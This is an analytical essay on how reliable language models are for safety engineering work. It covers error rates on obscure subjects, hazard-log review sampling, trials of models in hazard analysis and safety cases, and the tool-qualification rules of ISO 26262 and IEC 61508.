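If a model's average error rate on a benchmark is e, and a fraction w of the questions are about obscure subjects, then its error rate on those questions is at most e/w. Suppose a model gets 2% of questions about common subjects wrong and 40% of questions about obscure ones, and only one benchmark question in a hundred is about an obscure subject. Its average error rate is then about 2.4%. Dividing that by 1% gives a limit of 240%, so the average doesn't rule out any error rate on obscure subjects.

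This is a sound objection to relying on an average, but not to measurement in general. A developer could report separate results for common and rare subjects, as several of the tests of real people did. Those results would still only cover subjects about as rare as those tested, and a component from a small supplier is probably rarer than anything with a Wikipedia article.

### A hazard log with 200 statements

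Suppose the same model drafts a hazard log with 200 statements, 180 about common subjects and 20 about one obscure part. The error rates are invented for illustration.

| | Common subjects | Obscure part | Whole log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Error rate | 2% | 40% | 5.8% |
| Expected errors | 3.6 | 8 | 11.6 |

An engineer who relied on the benchmark's 2.4% would expect about five errors instead of nearly twelve. If a reviewer checks 20 statements at random, the check will find about one error on average and leave more than ten. About three times in ten it will find none, and the log will show no errors. If the reviewer instead checks the 20 statements about the obscure part, the check will find eight errors on average and leave 3.6. A random check would have to cover about 138 statements to find as many.

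The eight errors also concern the same part. If that part is a relief valve, all eight could undermine the same protection, so a count of errors may understate the danger.

The reviewer could find the errors with fewer checks if the wording indicated where they were. A recent test of code generation suggests that it sometimes does, at least in newer models. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on programming tasks that were impossible or involved things that don't exist, and classed 66% of the hallucinations as confident fabrications. The two oldest models hedged only 4% of their hallucinations, but the three models that hallucinated least hedged 29%. If the model in the example also hedged 29% of its errors, a reviewer who checked every hedged statement would find about 3.4 of the 11.6 errors. That is better than a random check of 20 statements, provided the model didn't hedge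 many true statements too, but the reviewer would still miss more than eight errors.

### When several models agree

In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, Chambers (2025) suggests asking at least three AI systems the same question. He was writing about everyday matters, such as how to put a rented Citroën in reverse, but the method is also tempting for a hazard log.

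The value of checking one model's answers against another's depends on how often their wrong answers match. Suppose two models each get 60% of questions about the obscure part of a subject right, and whether one errs has no bearing on whether the other does. Both will be right on 36% of the questions and both wrong on 16%. If their answers match in 10% of the cases where both are wrong, only about 4% of the answers they agree on are wrong. If they match in 80% of those cases, about 26% are wrong. That is still better than the 40% error rate of either model alone, but a reviewer who treated agreement as confirmation would accept about one false statement for every three true ones.

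Two models' wrong answers are more likely to match when both fall back on what is usually true. If most valves of a certain type close when they lose power, two models that know nothing about an exception will probably both say that it closes. The University of York's *Using Large Language Models for Failure Logic Analysis* offers slight evidence of this tendency. In an informal trial it describes, custom chatbots with weak instructions drifted towards generic answers instead of keeping to the intended use.

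This is the weakest part of the argument because the models in Tan and colleagues' study rarely shared persistent errors. The argument here is stronger for models that search the web.

### How many checks are enough

A team could try to show by testing that errors are rare enough to ignore. If a model is wrong with probability p on each statement, the probability that n randomly chosen statements are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, the team needs about 3,000 checks with no errors. If it finds one error, it needs about 4,700 checks in total.

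A small sample sets only a weak limit on the error rate. If all 20 randomly chosen statements in the hazard log are correct, the reviewer can conclude only that the error rate is below about 14%, so the log could still contain up to 28 errors.

The result also applies only to the mix of subjects that the team sampled. If 300 of the 3,000 error-free checks concerned obscure parts, the upper bound on the error rate for those parts is 1%. If only 30 did, the bound is 10%. Each check needs a reliable source for the correct answer, and a poorly documented part may not have one. The team would also have to repeat the checks for a new version of the model, because it could behave differently.

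Engineers don't normally rely on testing alone. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) set out the principles of classical assurance in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* and say that testing by itself is insufficient. With conventional software, engineers can also examine the design and explain why it should work, but such explanations cover only fragments of what happens inside a language model.

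### Trials in hazard analysis

The first published trials tested whether a model could help with hazard analysis at all. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) used ChatGPT to analyse three versions of a water heater. They followed STPA, a method in which analysts ask what would happen if a controller gave each command too early, too late or not at all. Both researchers then marked every word of the 78 answers as useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

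| Version of the heater | Questions | Answers with something useful | Answers with an error | Incorrect words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 6 | 83% | 50% | 11% |
| Intermediate | 28 | 71% | 50% | 16% |
| Most complex | 44 | 57% | 66% | 36% |

True and false statements often appeared side by side. When asked whether opening the inflow valve too early could overheat the outgoing water, ChatGPT correctly answered no. In the same flat tone, it then correctly stated that the valve controls the flow into the tank and incorrectly added that the valve doesn't affect the temperature of the outgoing water. Cold water coming in lowers that temperature.

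Diemert and Weber chose a water heater partly to avoid niche terms that might be missing from the training data. Their figures therefore show how an old model performed in a favourable case, and the increase in errors comes from the system's complexity rather than from unfamiliar terms.

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine much newer models, including GPT-5.5, on 3,000 cases from real car industry projects. In every case, a car produces drive force when it shouldn't. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, engineers rate how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could avoid the harm. A fixed table converts these ratings into a risk class, from QM, which needs only ordinary quality management, through A, B and C to D, which has the strictest requirements.

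The best model, GPT-5.5, had a macro-F1 score of 0.261 out of 1 on risk class. Macro-F1 gives rare classes as much weight as common ones. A few simple rules based on speed, weather and distance scored 0.171 and beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. On controllability, the rating for how easily people could avoid the harm, the rules beat 13 of the 18.

Whether an error overstates or understates the risk matters as much as the number of errors. In one example the engineers chose class B and the model chose D, which would waste money but would not make the car less safe. The dangerous error is rating a case QM when it needs special protection. Across the nine models, this happened in 14.9% of the cases that the engineers put in classes A to C, and in 41.0% when the prompt also asked the models to write out their reasoning. Reviewers may also find these ratings more convincing because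 they come with written reasons.

Wu and colleagues describe the models' hazard descriptions as plausible. Most models scored above 0.9 for naming the people at risk, but none scored above 0.2 for reproducing the chain of events that leads to harm. The low scores may be too harsh, because in one published example the engineers' description mentions a downhill road that a model could hardly have inferred from the scenario printed with it. The task also required judgement about familiar traffic situations, so the models' poor ratings are not evidence about subjects with little training data. They do show that a model can describe a hazard fluently and still rate it poorly.

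### Drafting and criticising safety cases

Graydon and Lehman found 14 works that proposed using language models for assurance arguments. Seven were about generating arguments, six about finding defeaters (reasons why an argument might fail) and four about translating arguments into formal notation. Some covered more than one use. Only eight described a study of whether the proposed use works.

Some of these studies tested a model on notation, which it could have learned from online manuals. Others compared its output with arguments or defeaters that people had written. In one, a model found more than half of the defeaters for 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. But the examples came from papers published before the models' training data ended, so the models may have been repeating what they had read. The examples were also small and academic. Graydon and Lehman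 conclude that there is no evidence that any such ability extends to full safety arguments in any field.

A model's training data is likely to cover published examples better than a new system documented only in a company's confidential files. A test on published examples would therefore tend to overstate how well the model handles the new system.

Models also make mistakes as reviewers. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes Gemini 2.0 Flash's review of the safety case for GPCA, a drug infusion pump. The document used the label G3 for two different goals, one with no supporting evidence and one that was plainly supported. Gemini flagged both as unsupported. A false alarm like this wastes some of a reviewer's time. It would be worse if a model marked an unsupported goal as fine, because people might not look at that goal again.

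Other researchers are more positive about a limited role. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models*, Seldon (2025) compared hazard analyses and safety requirements from models with those of experienced engineers. Seldon recommends using models to help with documentation and knowledge transfer, but not to replace expertise. *Culture Clashes* (2026) examines possible uses throughout the engineering of safety-critical systems. It predicts substantial gains in efficiency but warns that the output may not meet the required quality.

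### Qualifying the tool

Safety engineers already have rules for software tools that can introduce mistakes. According to itemis' *Tool qualification*, ISO 26262 requires a team to qualify a tool only if an error in it could pass undetected into the product. itemis advises teams to work out how the tool can affect safety, detect as many of its errors as possible elsewhere in the process, and qualify the tool only for what remains. A team may therefore use an unreliable tool if later checks reliably catch its errors. Confident errors make that condition hard to meet, because the checks can't focus on the statements most likely to be false.

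ISO 26262 offers four ways to qualify a tool, but none suits a general-purpose language model well. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials* describes three of them in detail.

| Method | Difficulty with a language model |
|---|---|
| A record of successful use | Developers replace models often, and users may never notice a confident error |
| Assessment of how the supplier developed the tool | Developers of leading models keep much of their training private |
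| Validation by testing | The tests must cover the obscure subjects that the team will ask about |
| Development under a safety standard | Developers did not build general-purpose models this way |

IEC 61508 sorts tools into classes T1 to T3 according to how they can affect the finished software. A model that writes code fits this scheme because its mistakes can end up in the program, but a model that drafts hazard logs fits less well. If it omits a hazard, the engineers may never write the requirement that would have controlled it, even though the model wrote none of the program.

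Validas' *Tool qualification for high risk AI applications*, a vendor's guide, is more optimistic and states that engineers can apply both standards to AI development tools. It rates AI that only assists engineers as one level less critical than AI that makes decisions automatically. The lower rating is reasonable if the engineers really make the decisions. But research on automation bias would predict that they usually accept what the model writes, and if so, the rating relies too much on their supervision.

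Specific guidance is still at an early stage. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Ladkin replied to Chambers in July 2025 that, as far as he knew, the aviation software standards made no provision for code from a language model. Salisbury CND's *AI & Nuclear Regulation* (2025), a campaign group's repost of a trade-press item, reports that Britain's nuclear regulator was considering AI-enhanced drafting of safety assessments as part of a review of its principles. A strategy paper from the Nuclear Institute, the British professional body, calls for guidance on generative AI in safety case support. NASA's handbook entry *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance* sets out expectations for AI in the agency's own software and decision-making, including human oversight and the management of uncertainty.

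### Engineers make confident errors too

People wrote false statements in safety documents long before language models existed, and they seldom marked them as doubtful. The researchers who exposed ChatGPT's mistakes about Ludgate also list some of their own, including a talk in which they gave the length of a planned memory store as 500 metres instead of 500 feet. They also cite a published biography's false claim that Ludgate won a student prize at Trinity College Dublin. He never attended university, and the college founded the prize, which is named after him, 69 years after his death. In the SAFARI project, two functional-safety engineers reviewing the same cases agreed on only about 90% of the annotations, and a senior colleague settled the rest.

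The fair comparison is therefore between a team with a model and the same team without one. Graydon and Lehman agree that the performance of the complete system, including people, is what matters. But they reject the assumption that automation must be good because humans err. Supervising a model is a different task from writing an analysis, and they point out that nobody knows how well people supervise models. They also suggest that researchers include a cheaper alternative in the comparison, which is to give engineers a checklist of common defeaters.

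People and language models are also likely to make errors in different parts of a safety argument. A team can ask a specialist to write the statements about an obscure part, and the specialist can usually say where a figure came from. A model is weakest on those parts, and when asked for its sources on Ludgate, ChatGPT invented them.

Independent review is a stronger reply. A draft hazard log is not a finished safety case, and reviewers in many industries already check work that they didn't write. If they compare every statement with a datasheet or a test result, it doesn't matter whether a person or a model wrote it. A review that caught 90% of the errors in the example would leave about one. This reply works wherever reviewers do check everything, but anyone who makes it accepts the argument's conclusion that they have to. The model then saves time on writing the log but not on verifying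 it, and Graydon and Lehman doubt that automating the typing saves enough to justify a risk to safety.

The best reason to use a model is that it may find hazards that people miss. A missed hazard is also an unmarked error, and reviewers can't check a statement that isn't there. Diemert and Weber designed their method around the possibility that a model will find such hazards. They don't require the model to be right, since even a wrong answer can reveal an ambiguity or an unstated assumption in the system description. If a model suggests ten hazards and nine are nonsense, the engineers lose an hour or so but may find one hazard that would have hurt someone. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, expects that engineers who now have to justify using AI will one day have to justify not using it.

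This benefit depends on what the team lets the model do. Wrongly ruling out a hazard can remove a protection, while wrongly adding one creates unnecessary work. A team could therefore freely accept the hazards the model suggests, but require independent evidence whenever it dismisses a hazard or lowers its rating. This rule would have caught the cases that the SAFARI models wrongly rated QM, if the engineers had followed it. Even then, the model may know too little about obscure parts to suggest the hazards peculiar to them.

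Alexander (2026), in *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens*, raises a problem that more accurate models would not solve. He argues that the value of a hazard analysis is the insight engineers gain into their system while doing it, and that nobody can judge from the finished document how much insight they gained. A team that starts from a model's list of hazards may produce a better document but understand the system less well. Engineers could reduce this risk by listing hazards themselves before asking the model what they missed. Whether this works is a question about human performance, which Graydon and Lehman say researchers need to study by experiment.
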